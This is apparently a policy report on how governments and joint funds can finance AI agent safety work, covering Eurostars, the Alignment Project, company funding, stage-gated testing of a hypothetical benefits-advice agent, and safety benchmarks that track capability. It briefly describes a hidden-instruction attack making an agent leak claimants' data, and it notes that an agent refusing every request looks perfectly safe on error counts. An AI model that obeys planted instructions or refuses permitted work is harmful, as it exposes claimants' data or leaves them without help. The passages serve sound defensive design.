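Eurostars, a joint programme for small and medium-sized companies that do research, gives some idea of how large the loss can be. Thirty-three countries took part, and its budget for 2008 to 2013 was €472 million, a quarter of it from the European Commission.

Eurostars used a virtual common pot, so some companies missed out on a grant only because their country had run out of money, while companies next to them in the ranking got one. Czarnitzki and Hünermund (2019) used these budget shortfalls to estimate the effect of the grants (*Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*). On average, the grants had no effect on jobs or sales. Grants to high-quality projects did have a positive effect, but a virtual pot funds fewer of those projects than a common pot. Czarnitzki and Hünermund estimate that a common pot would have created 53%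 more jobs and led to 48% higher sales.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact percentages. If the average effect was close to zero, 53% more jobs might mean only a few extra jobs. The estimated cost penalty also roughly doubled between versions of the research. The 2016 column reported that each job created by a grant cost 27% more under the virtual pot than it would have under a common one, while the 2019 figure implies that each job cost 53% more for a fixed budget.

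Eurostars was a joint programme with a rigorous evaluation, but it was not aimed at AI agents, and a company's headcount is a poor measure of safety research. The explanation for the loss applies to agent safety better than the numbers do. A virtual common pot wastes money only to the extent that higher-ranked projects turn out better. In a field this new, reviewers may be able to identify the few outstanding proposals and the hopeless ones, but not tell the eighth-best from the fourteenth. If so, swapping one middling project for another does little harm, and governments should worry mainly about losing projects near the top of the list.

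### Adding a shared reserve

Pooling only part of their money can let governments recover much of what they lose in a virtual pot. In the example with countries A, B and C, suppose that A's best proposals rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, B's rank 3, 6 and 11, and C's rank 9, 14 and 20. Each government keeps £2 million for its own applicants and puts £1 million into a shared reserve for projects from any of the three countries.

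| Arrangement | Projects from A | Projects from B | Projects from C | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Virtual common pot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Reserve first, then national money | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6.1 |
| National money first, then reserve | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.7 |

Pooling a third of the money in a reserve recovers about three quarters of the lost quality if the fund spends the reserve last, because it can then send the whole reserve to the country that has good proposals left and no money. If the fund spends the reserve first, some of it goes to projects that A and B would have paid for anyway.

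Hünermund and Licht propose the other order, in which the shared money goes to the best-ranked projects first. Even so, they report a simulation of Eurostars in which treating the European Commission's 25% as a common pot would have avoided much of the extra cost.

In EU co-funded partnerships, national funding bodies run research programmes together and the EU adds money. ERA-LEARN (2026) counts 22 of them among the 60 European Partnerships planned for 2021 to 2027. The EU covers 30% or 50% of the eligible costs, depending on what the partnership does, so it adds at least €3 million for every €7 million of national spending.

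The national funding bodies sign a grant agreement with the European Commission and a consortium agreement with one another. The consortium agreement sets out how they will run the partnership and share the EU's money. Researchers don't sign either agreement. They apply under their own country's rules and get their money from its funding body, so team members from different countries may face different rules on what they can spend it on.

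Part of the EU's contribution tops up the national budgets, and the rest fills gaps where a country has run out of money partway down the ranking of proposals. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* advises funding bodies not to insist on equal shares of the top-up, and to look for more money at home before asking for help with a gap. Otherwise a country could deliberately contribute too little and let the EU make up the difference.

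Governments that want to set up a partnership on agents this way should check what will be available after 2027. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission opens call for evidence on European Partnerships* (2026), the proposal for the EU's 2028–2034 research programme would simplify how partnerships operate and limit their number.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a British-led international fund, is much more relevant to AI agents than Eurostars is. It funds alignment research, the study of how to build AI that does what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

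The UK AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The other public backers at the launch were two British research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a research organisation that the Canadian government helps to fund. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund also contributed.

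In February 2026, the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the total had reached £27 million. The new backers were Australia's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Microsoft, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. That made sixteen backers, but with only three national governments represented among them.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and the fund paid for 60, so fewer than 8% of applications succeeded. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects.

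The winners were in just eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This may only reflect where alignment researchers work. But opening a competition to the whole world does not by itself distribute the money widely, which matters for a fund that aims to be inclusive.

The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in plain language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, including what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli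 are testing a training method whose results might be easier to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, cloud computing, and advice from the institute's own researchers. The cloud computing matters because a university group may have a good idea for testing agents but no money to run the tests. The fund normally paid monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional circumstances, so small charities needed savings or a bank loan.

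#### One competition, several funders

Applicants to the Alignment Project filled in one form, but the funders did not pool all their money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria after the shared selection process. According to the institute's *How to apply*, British government grants came with a standard, non-negotiable agreement, while other funders might set different terms.

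According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grant recipients own what they produce, but they give the project a free, worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. Companies that applied might be offered venture capital instead of a grant, with investors taking a share of the business.

Canada's contribution shows how a government can join an international fund and still spend its money at home. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that CIFAR backed four projects, two led from Toronto and two from Alberta. Each gets C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. The first-year grants total C$660,000, so CIFAR's C$1 million commitment presumably leaves room for extensions or other support.

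CIFAR's part therefore worked like a virtual common pot inside a British-led competition. Canadian ministers could show that the money went to Canadian laboratories, and CIFAR did not have to set up its own international competition. The Canadian grants are also much smaller than the project's average of £450,000, which can happen when the size of a team's grant depends on which backer funds it.

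#### How much of this is about agents?

The Alignment Project funds alignment research in general, but much of its agenda applies to agents. The two main questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* are both about actions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

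One of the four Canadian projects deals with agents directly. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto plans to use game theory to find guarantees that hold when several AI agents work together without supervision. Kraprayoon argued that companies are less likely to study this kind of problem themselves.

A future joint call could explicitly ask for this sort of work on agents. A panel could compare ten proposals on how agents cooperate more easily than it could compare game theory with particle physics. But a narrow call might put off people like Bergemann and Morris, who come from other fields and may not think of themselves as agent researchers.

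#### The second round

When the institute announced the first winners in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer, and the project's website still gave that date in March. By August the institute had written there that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason on the site, so it would be wrong to assume that the money ran out or that the first round went badly. Whatever the reason, a university can't easily hire someone for a field whose main international fund might not hold another competition. Governments that want to draw people into agent safety should commit money for two or three rounds before they announce the first, even if this makes each round smaller.

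### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project about £5.6 million, which is a fifth of the total and roughly ten times CIFAR's C$1 million. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about twelve projects at the average grant size.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not influence how the fund chose projects, and would only increase the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. If that is right, the grant probably had high additionality, because without it the fund would have had to turn down about a dozen projects that reviewers had judged good enough, although some might have found money elsewhere.

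But OpenAI also has a stake in what the researchers find. One of them might show that a safety method the company relies on does not work. Another might invent a method that saves the company from developing its own, and taxpayers would then share a cost that OpenAI could have paid in full. Researchers who hope for another grant, or a job, may also be slow to criticise a company that funds their field.

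The institute has its own conflict of interest because it tests OpenAI's models. If its grants come to depend on OpenAI's money, it has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, even if nobody at OpenAI asks for a favour.

The project's published rules include several protections, but most of them leave a gap.

| Protection | Gap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has stated that its money does not influence selection | This is OpenAI's own statement, and the project's guidance lets every funder score applications by its own criteria |
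| The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage | The guidance for applicants does not explain what happens when a funder has one |
| The final panel excludes the institute's staff who helped applicants improve their proposals | This stops staff from favouring teams they have worked with, but does nothing about funders |
| Researchers own their results | The project can pass on its free licence, possibly to the AI companies that back it |
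| Standard grant reporting rules generally apply to publication | Limits on publishing depend on the funder and the project, and applicants should check before releasing results |

The most serious gap is in the rules on publication. The institute told applicants that it would probably decide case by case whether researchers needed approval to publish. There can be good reasons to withhold a result, for example if it is a working method for hijacking agents already in use. But a company should not be able to withhold a result because it is embarrassing, and case-by-case decisions make it hard for outsiders to tell which reason applied.

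A joint fund could close most of these gaps at little cost. It could accept company money only into a shared reserve, and spend that reserve strictly in the order of a ranking the panel had already finished, so that the company could not favour a topic or a team. The fund could also let a public body decide whether to delay publication, require it to state the reason, and set a time limit.

Under these rules, the fund would still depend on the company, which could decline to pay next time. A cap on any one company's share would reduce that dependence. If OpenAI withdrew from a fund the size of the Alignment Project, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, a damaging loss but not enough to close it.

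The UK AI Security Institute's own Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profits up to £200,000 a project. According to the institute's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that would not happen without the funding. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain why they needed its money, but did not make this one of its five selection criteria. The Challenge Fund's rule would be useful in a joint fund too, especially one backed by AI companies, because those companies might otherwise have paid for some of the research themselves.

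Britain looks set to rely more on company contributions. Under a government plan from October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The resources could include cash as well as computing or access to models, which are harder to replace than cash if a company withdraws. A joint fund that accepts such help should agree on its cash value and on the right to spend that amount with another supplier.

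## Writing safety requirements into the funding rules

A fund can influence how carefully its grantees work, but it has to write down its requirements before it signs anything. It can include them in nine parts of the funding rules: the topic of the call, who may apply, how reviewers score proposals, which costs the grant covers, the tests between stages, who runs those tests, what the team must report when something goes wrong, what the team may publish, and when it must return money.

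Suppose the developer of the minority-language benefits adviser has won the €680,000 grant it needs. At first the agent only reads a claimant's documents and explains which benefits might apply. Later it drafts claims for a caseworker to approve, and finally it files some claims by itself. As the agent does more on its own, the harm a mistake can cause grows from a wasted afternoon to unpaid rent.

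### Before the award

The topic of a funding call matters most because it determines who applies. A call for "AI agents in public services" will attract people who want to build agents, while one for "ways to stop a benefits agent from filing a wrong claim" will attract people who study how agents fail. A fund that wants both groups could run two calls and require the builders to let the researchers test their agents.

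Eligibility rules can exclude teams that could not run an agent safely, however good their idea. For the adviser, the fund could require applicants to name a benefits office that has agreed to supply caseworkers and can switch the agent off.

Weighting safety in the scoring is less effective than it looks. Suppose one proposal gets 2 out of 10 for safety and 9 on everything else, while a rival gets 8 throughout. If safety carries 10% of the marks, the first proposal wins by 8.3 to 8. The rival wins only if safety carries more than a seventh of the marks. Setting a minimum safety score and rejecting any proposal below it is simpler.

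Cost rules can exclude safety work by accident. The Alignment Project, for example, generally does not pay for training, because the UK AI Security Institute expects teams to have the skills already. That is reasonable for research, but in applied projects, training caseworkers to catch an agent's mistakes is a safety measure. A fund for applied projects should list testing, monitoring and this kind of training as eligible costs, and stop teams from moving that money into development when they fall behind schedule.

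### Stage gates for the benefits adviser

A stage gate is a test that a project must pass before it receives its next payment or wider permissions. For the adviser, each gate could control both.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must pass first | Payment on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read a claimant's files and explain which benefits might apply | A data-protection check and a working off switch | €200,000 |
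| Drafting | Write claims for a caseworker to approve or correct | No serious failures in 300 independent test cases | €200,000 |
| Acting alone | File simple renewals, up to 50 a day, with no power to change bank details | No serious failures in 3,000 further cases, plus a separate attack test | €280,000 |

The fund has to define a serious failure before testing starts. It could be any error that would cost a claimant money, make them miss a deadline or show their private data to the wrong person. If the fund waits until after testing, the team will have an incentive to call each failure minor.

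The tester should work for the fund, not the developer, and should keep the test cases secret so that the developer can't tune the agent to them. Governments in a joint fund can share the attack tests, but each needs its own claims cases because benefit law differs between countries. In a virtual common pot, every country's contract has to make the next payment conditional on passing the test. Otherwise a team could fail and still be paid by another country.

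The drafting stage can supply much of the evidence for letting the agent act alone, because every draft a caseworker checks tests the agent on a real claimant. At 60 drafts a week, 3,000 cases take 50 weeks. But busy caseworkers sometimes approve drafts without reading them. The fund can measure how often errors get through by adding 100 known errors to the drafts, then removing any the caseworkers miss before the claims go out. If the caseworkers catch 80, they are probably missing about a fifth of the agent's own errors too.

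### What 300 clean tests show

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 cases. If an agent passes all 300, the fund can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% refers to the test's chance of rejecting an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more, not to the chance that this particular agent is good enough.

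After *n* cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. If 200,000 people each make one claim a year, a 1% failure rate means 2,000 serious failures and a 0.1% rate means 200. A rate of nearly 1% may be tolerable while caseworkers check every draft, but not when the agent acts alone.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 300 cases | Chance of passing 3,000 cases |
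|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 22% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

The gate also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing the 300-case test. A fund that finds this too harsh can use about 475 cases and allow one failure, which keeps the same limit. It must choose one version before seeing any results.

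Repeated attempts make the safety test easier to pass. An agent with a 1% failure rate that gets ten tries, each on 300 new cases, has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The fund should limit the number of attempts or make the test longer after each failure.

The extra certainty is also expensive. If an expert paid €40 an hour needs half an hour to write and check each case, 300 cases cost €6,000 and 3,000 cost €60,000, almost 9% of the grant.

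### When the calculation breaks

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 5% of claimants are unpaid carers, whose claims follow different rules. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, and if the agent handled all 15 correctly, the fund could conclude only that the failure rate for carers is below 18%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the fund needs about 300 carers' cases. Rewording existing cases adds little, because 30 cases written in ten ways each are much closer to 30 tests than to 300.

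A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the supplier updates the underlying model, the agent may make new mistakes. The fund can require the team to stay on one version of the model or to repeat the test after each change. The team also needs new test cases when benefit rules change, even if the agent stays the same.

This calculation doesn't hold for attackers, because they don't choose cases at random. Suppose an agent sends private data to a stranger when it reads a hidden instruction in an unusual payslip format that one claimant in 10,000 uses. A random test of 3,000 cases would miss this flaw 74% of the time, but a fraudster who finds it can exploit it in every payslip they submit. For this reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, and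 that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

The attack test should therefore give skilled people several weeks to break the agent, rather than only counting test cases. They may still miss something that a criminal finds later. Limiting the agent's permissions is better protection. If the agent has no access to bank details, an attacker who fools it cannot redirect a payment.

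### After the money goes out

Incident reporting works only if teams aren't punished for reporting honestly. A developer that loses its grant whenever it reports a wrong claim will report very few. Under a better rule, the developer would have to report the error within, say, three days, the agent would go back to drafting until someone finds the cause, and the fund would keep paying the team in the meantime. The fund should also send a summary to its other grantees, since their agents may have the same fault.

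Publication rules must cover results that help attackers. If testers find a sentence that makes the adviser leak data, the team could publish the type of attack and the defence immediately, but hold back the exact wording until other developers have had time to fix their agents. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether a technique makes dangerous misuse easier. A funder could ask for this assessment in the application, so that teams consider misuse early, and again before publication.

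Repayment is a weak threat against a small charity, which will usually have spent the money on salaries. It is also a better penalty for dishonesty than for failure, because a team that had to repay its grant whenever its agent failed a gate would take the same risk as a prize entrant without the chance of a large reward. The fund should stop further payments when an agent fails, and demand money back if the team hides an incident or gives the agent powers it hasn't qualified for. The Alignment Project's rules are broader, and let the funders end the grant or ask for a partial refund if a team can't finish and has no valid reason.

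### What real calls require

Three recent calls for safety research impose far fewer conditions than this, and mostly rely on the topic.

The Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, fund ways to protect the hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI, rather than ways to make the models safer. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase provided £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, and reviewers would assess applicants on the problems and risks their research addressed. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications, a shortlist of 82 and 20 awards of up to £200,000. Six of the 20 project titles mention agents, including an Oxford project on certifying agents that work through a computer's operating system and an Ulster project on agents in judicial decisions.

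Grantees own what they produce, but *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), published by what was then the AI Safety Institute, requires them to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and to release software as open source. They can agree an exception in writing, which matters for a project like Oxford's that might produce software for attacking agents as well as testing them.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for research on topics such as AI misuse and human oversight, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute says grantees attend regular meetings and report against financial and other measures. At first it planned to pay most teams only after approving their final report.

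Both of these are national funds. The 2026 call on multi-agent safety is joint and specifically about agents, but its only government backer is ARIA, the British research agency. The others are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total at up to $10 million. The money is for research on what happens when agents belonging to different people or companies interact.

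The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight selection criteria. One of them, "philanthropic fit", is whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This is a test of additionality, which is useful for a fund that includes money from Google. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally pays for long projects one year at a time and renews them if they make scientific progress. This works like a stage gate, but it doesn't test for safety.

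None of these three calls publishes a numerical safety test that projects must pass or a rule on reporting incidents, though the winners' contracts may add some. This is probably fine for most of the research, because a proof about how agents cooperate can't cause anyone to lose their benefits, but such conditions matter more when public money pays for a product.

#### Does Innovate UK score safety?

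In 2026, Innovate UK, the British government's agency for funding business innovation, ran *Frontier AI Discovery*, a competition for new AI models and systems. It offered at least £2.5 million for studies lasting up to three months. If the government approves the business case, successful teams can then bid for a share of at least £50 million, for projects costing £5 million to £10 million each.

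Assessors score ten questions, none of which is about the safety of the AI. The questions cover intellectual property, the technical plan, the team, the market, the route to market, wider impacts, project management, risks, the difference the grant would make, and value for money.

The question on wider impacts lists "health and safety" among eight possible social effects. The question on risks covers technical, commercial, managerial and environmental risks, and how the team will handle regulation and ethical issues. An applicant could discuss dangerous AI behaviour under either heading, but could also answer both questions without mentioning it, by writing about jobs and late deliveries. Innovate UK refuses to fund fully autonomous targeting, and some of its themes include robust or explainable AI, so individual projects may well do safety work, but the scoring doesn't require it.

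| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Multi-agent call | Frontier AI Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to £200,000 each | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Up to $1 million each | Projects costing £25,000 to £50,000, then £5 million to £10 million |
| Who can lead | UK universities, companies and non-profits | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities and non-profits in any country | UK organisations, including companies |
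| How safety comes in | It is the topic, and reviewers consider the risks addressed | It is the topic | It is the topic | A ban on fully autonomous targeting, with no scored safety question |
| What later money depends on | A separate second phase, guided by the first | Progress reports | Scientific progress, reviewed each year | Success in the first phase and an approved business case |

Innovate UK exists to help British companies grow, so its questions are understandably mainly commercial. But it already rejects proposals that lack a named baseline, measures and numerical targets for technical performance, and it could easily extend that rule to safety. The developer of the benefits adviser would then have to state how often caseworkers make serious mistakes today, what rate the agent should reach, and how the team will measure it. The time to add this requirement would be before the large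 second-phase grants, since a three-month feasibility study is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Safety work that mainly raises capability

A call for safety research gives applicants a reason to describe their existing work as safety. Even honest projects can be hard to classify, because genuine safety research can also advance capability, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes. So a funder needs to know whether a project makes AI safer than it would become anyway as models improve.

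In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offered an early way to check how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They scored a set of chat models on general capability, using a statistical method that finds the main pattern in the models' results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

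| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

A company could therefore raise its score on the first three benchmarks just by training a bigger model. On the last two, more capable models tended to do worse. The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another such measure had only 20%. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks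 have one.

Those were chat models from 2024 or earlier. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, has models read records of what agents did and label them safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

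The correlation with capability also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge. Scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with an R-Judge score that counts safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 with one that counts just the safe records. A funder that asked only for "the correlation with capability" could get either figure from the same benchmark.

Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But it resisted only 32% of hidden instructions on another benchmark, and labelled only 4% of harmless records as harmless on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task.

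Small samples made this worse. With seven models, high AgentHarm scores seemed to go with low R-Judge scores (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models. All of these models are now old, but testing newer ones would not fix a scoring rule that rewards answering "unsafe" every time.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding only work for which the correlation, ρ, is below a threshold, because above it a bigger fund doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's model, a share 1 − ρ of the money speeds up safety and a share ρ speeds up capability. With ρ at 0.3, €7 million of a €10 million fund would speed up safety and €3 million would speed up capability.

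The idea is purely theoretical, and a correlation between two rankings of models doesn't really measure a share of a budget. A strict threshold would also reject useful work, such as getting an agent to misread fewer payslips, which makes it both more capable and safer for the claimant.

#### A way to screen projects

A better screen would compare the project's method with simply switching to a newer model. Suppose two teams ask for money to make the benefits adviser safer. One has a method for making it reason more carefully, and the other has a filter that removes hidden instructions from documents. The fund tests both on the current agent, and then tests the agent with a newer model and neither method. The results might look like this:

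| Version of the adviser | Wrong claims | Attacks that succeed | General capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 4% | 20% | 70 |
| With careful reasoning | 2% | 19% | 78 |
| With the filter | 4% | 2% | 70 |
| With a newer model only | 2% | 20% | 80 |

Careful reasoning helps claimants, but so does the newer model, which will be available without a grant. Safety money is better spent on the filter because it does something the newer model doesn't. The fund should also count how many claims each version completes, because an agent that refuses every request makes no wrong claims and resists every attack.

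Theoretical projects have nothing to test yet, so reviewers could ask which failure would remain if models simply became more capable, and why. This should be easier to answer for a researcher working on collusion between agents, since more capable agents might collude better, than for someone who has relabelled a project on general accuracy as safety work.

### Will heavy conditions drive away small teams?

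The Challenge Fund shows that funding conditions can be a problem for small teams. Three months after the launch, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears in response to feedback from potential applicants. A team that spends £200,000 evenly over a year has to cover the full amount itself if it is paid only at the end, but needs only about £33,000 of its own if each payment arrives a month after the spending it covers.

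The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* says the change should help smaller organisations in particular. The fund had already received more than a hundred applications under the old terms, and the institute does not say how many small teams those terms put off. Paying late is a way to protect public money and does little to make an agent safer, so a fund could stop doing it and still keep every safety test.

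Testing costs are harder on small teams because the costs don't shrink with the grant. The adviser's two claims tests cost €66,000, which is about 10% of a €680,000 grant but two-thirds of a €100,000 one. Paying for testing separately and sharing the attack tests among all the fund's projects would remove this disadvantage. The fund should also treat testing as a direct cost. Schmidt Sciences, for example, caps overheads at 10% of any project it funds in the multi-agent call, and a charity that had to count its safety staff as overhead would soon reach that limit.

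Yearly renewals can also cause problems, because some universities can't hire a researcher without several years of funding in hand. Schmidt Sciences makes exceptions for universities that can prove this.

The conditions should depend on what the agent is allowed to do, not on who builds it. A three-person charity whose agent only explains the rules should face a short data-protection check, while a large company whose agent files claims on its own should face all 3,000 test cases. If the charity can't get its agent through the longer test, it can keep the agent at the drafting stage, where a caseworker still reads every claim.

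## Directing the money towards broad social benefit

An agent can pass every safety test and still mostly help people who were already well served. For example, an agent that advises people on benefits may never harm anyone, but if it runs only on new phones, it will miss many of the claimants who need it most. A fund that promises to be inclusive has to make choices that outsiders can check against that promise.

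### Six choices to check

| Choice | A criterion the fund can check | How to meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem | Claimants and caseworkers vote on a shortlist before the call opens, and the fund publishes the result | Officials hold one consultation after they have written the call |
| Who may apply | At least 30% of the money goes to organisations that have never had a public grant | A large company sets up a new subsidiary to apply |
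| Languages and disabilities | Blind users, and speakers of each language, complete at least 90% as many claims as other users | The team translates the menus and runs an automatic accessibility check |
| Who can afford it | The agent costs a claimant less than €2 a year, including phone data, for five years after the grant | The agent is free during the pilot only |
| Who the team tests it on | At least 300 cases from each main group, with separate results | The team tests every group but publishes one average |
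| Open code and data | An outside engineer can install the published version in a day and repeat the tests | The team publishes code that does nothing without a private model |

The thresholds are only examples, but each is based on something the fund can count. An average can hide poor results for a small group. Unpaid carers are only 5% of claimants, so if the adviser handles half of their claims correctly and 97.4% of everyone else's, its average is still 95%, and a team could publish that figure without mentioning carers.

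Rules on who may apply often look more open than they are. *Eligibility & Judging Criteria*, published by the Manchester Prize, a British AI prize, allows entries from individuals as well as companies and charities, and says that an entrant's track record doesn't matter. That removes one barrier, but entrants must still do months of unpaid work, so a fund should also publish who applied, who won and how much each partner received.

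Openness is just as easy to promise. The French government's *Deliverables and Evaluation* asked teams at one hackathon to present their project's potential as an open-source "digital commons", which a team can do in one slide. *Crowdsourcing AI and Machine Learning solutions for SDGs*, from the United Nations telecoms agency ITU, sets rules that are easier to check. Entrants who keep their code private are expected to describe their training data, state what computer the program needs, and supply test cases with results. ITU also recommends a packaged copy with everything needed to run the program. The developer of the benefits adviser could use invented claimants' files as test cases, since it couldn't publish real ones.

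As with safety tests, the grant should cover the cost of these checks, including pay for blind testers. Otherwise the team has a reason to use a few friends as testers instead.

### The G7 GovAI Grand Challenge

At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders announced a joint challenge on AI in public services. They also set up the G7 AI Network, which brings together the officials in charge of AI adoption in each member country and the EU.

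Canada ran the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge during its G7 presidency. It published four problems on 17 November 2025 and gave teams until 1 December to propose solutions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Launch of the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2025), ten participants could receive up to C$10,000 each, from a total of C$100,000. Students, researchers, companies, charities and public servants from the G7 and the EU could enter, but Canadian federal employees could not receive funding, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*.

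More than 100 entries arrived. In March 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026) announced seven winning projects:

- an accessible way to fill in government forms
- help for human experts with analytic tasks
- faster routine and administrative work in hospitals
- action against financial misinformation on social media
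- analysis of public debate across different platforms
- monitoring of structures so that engineers can plan maintenance
- detection and removal of bias in government communications

Seven awards of C$10,000 come to C$70,000, so the challenge probably paid out less than its advertised total.

#### Who paid

The Canadian government paid the prize money, as Japan's Digital Agency had told Japanese applicants it would in *We posted the outline of the hackathon* (2025). Canada's public spending records list C$10,000 for a recipient in Munich (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs*), and other entries from the Secretariat list the same sum for recipients in Edmonton and in Battle, England. Sowa, co-owner of an American company, told colleagues in *AI Grand Challenge Awards* (2026) that the company had also won a grant.

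The other governments helped in kind. The *G7 AI Network* page on GCWiki, the Canadian government's wiki, lists their tasks as publicising the challenge, sharing tools and lessons, and suggesting software for a common catalogue. The Italian government, for example, promoted it in *Italy Supports the GovAI Challenge to Promote the Ethical Use of AI* (2025). The challenge was therefore joint in its publicity and eligibility, but Canada alone funded it. One advantage was that Canada could reward a good idea from Munich without asking Germany to pay.

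#### A winning project

The University of Alberta's *UAlberta Computing Science Students Win G7 GovAI Challenge* (2026) describes ReadyForm AI, which three graduate students built for people with visual impairments. The tool opens a government PDF form in a high-contrast window, asks for each answer aloud, scrolls to the right box, and turns what the user says into text in the required format. Because the user answers every question, the tool acts less independently than most agents.

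The project does well on some of the six choices. It uses speech models that a government can run on its own computers, so personal details don't have to go to an outside company. It also covers all the official languages of the G7, but these are mostly widely spoken languages that companies already serve. The university reports no tests with visually impaired users, and a fund would need such tests before it could say the tool works for them.

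The challenge was less accessible than the winning entry. The Digital Agency told Japanese applicants that the event would be in English and that each team of four needed an engineer and an English speaker. A group of blind claimants in Osaka might understand the problem with forms better than other applicants but be unable to enter because they had no engineer or English speaker.

#### What C$10,000 can buy

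With seven winners among about 100 entries, prize money averaged C$700 per entry, or about C$4.40 an hour if four people each worked 40 hours on an entry. Few people would enter for that, so most entrants probably wanted experience, publicity or contact with officials, like many of the teams in the Automotive X Prize.

Excluding staff time, the competition cost Canada less than C$700 for each idea it received, and students could compete alongside companies. A small prize like this is a reasonable way to find out which problems people want to work on and whether a rough solution is possible.

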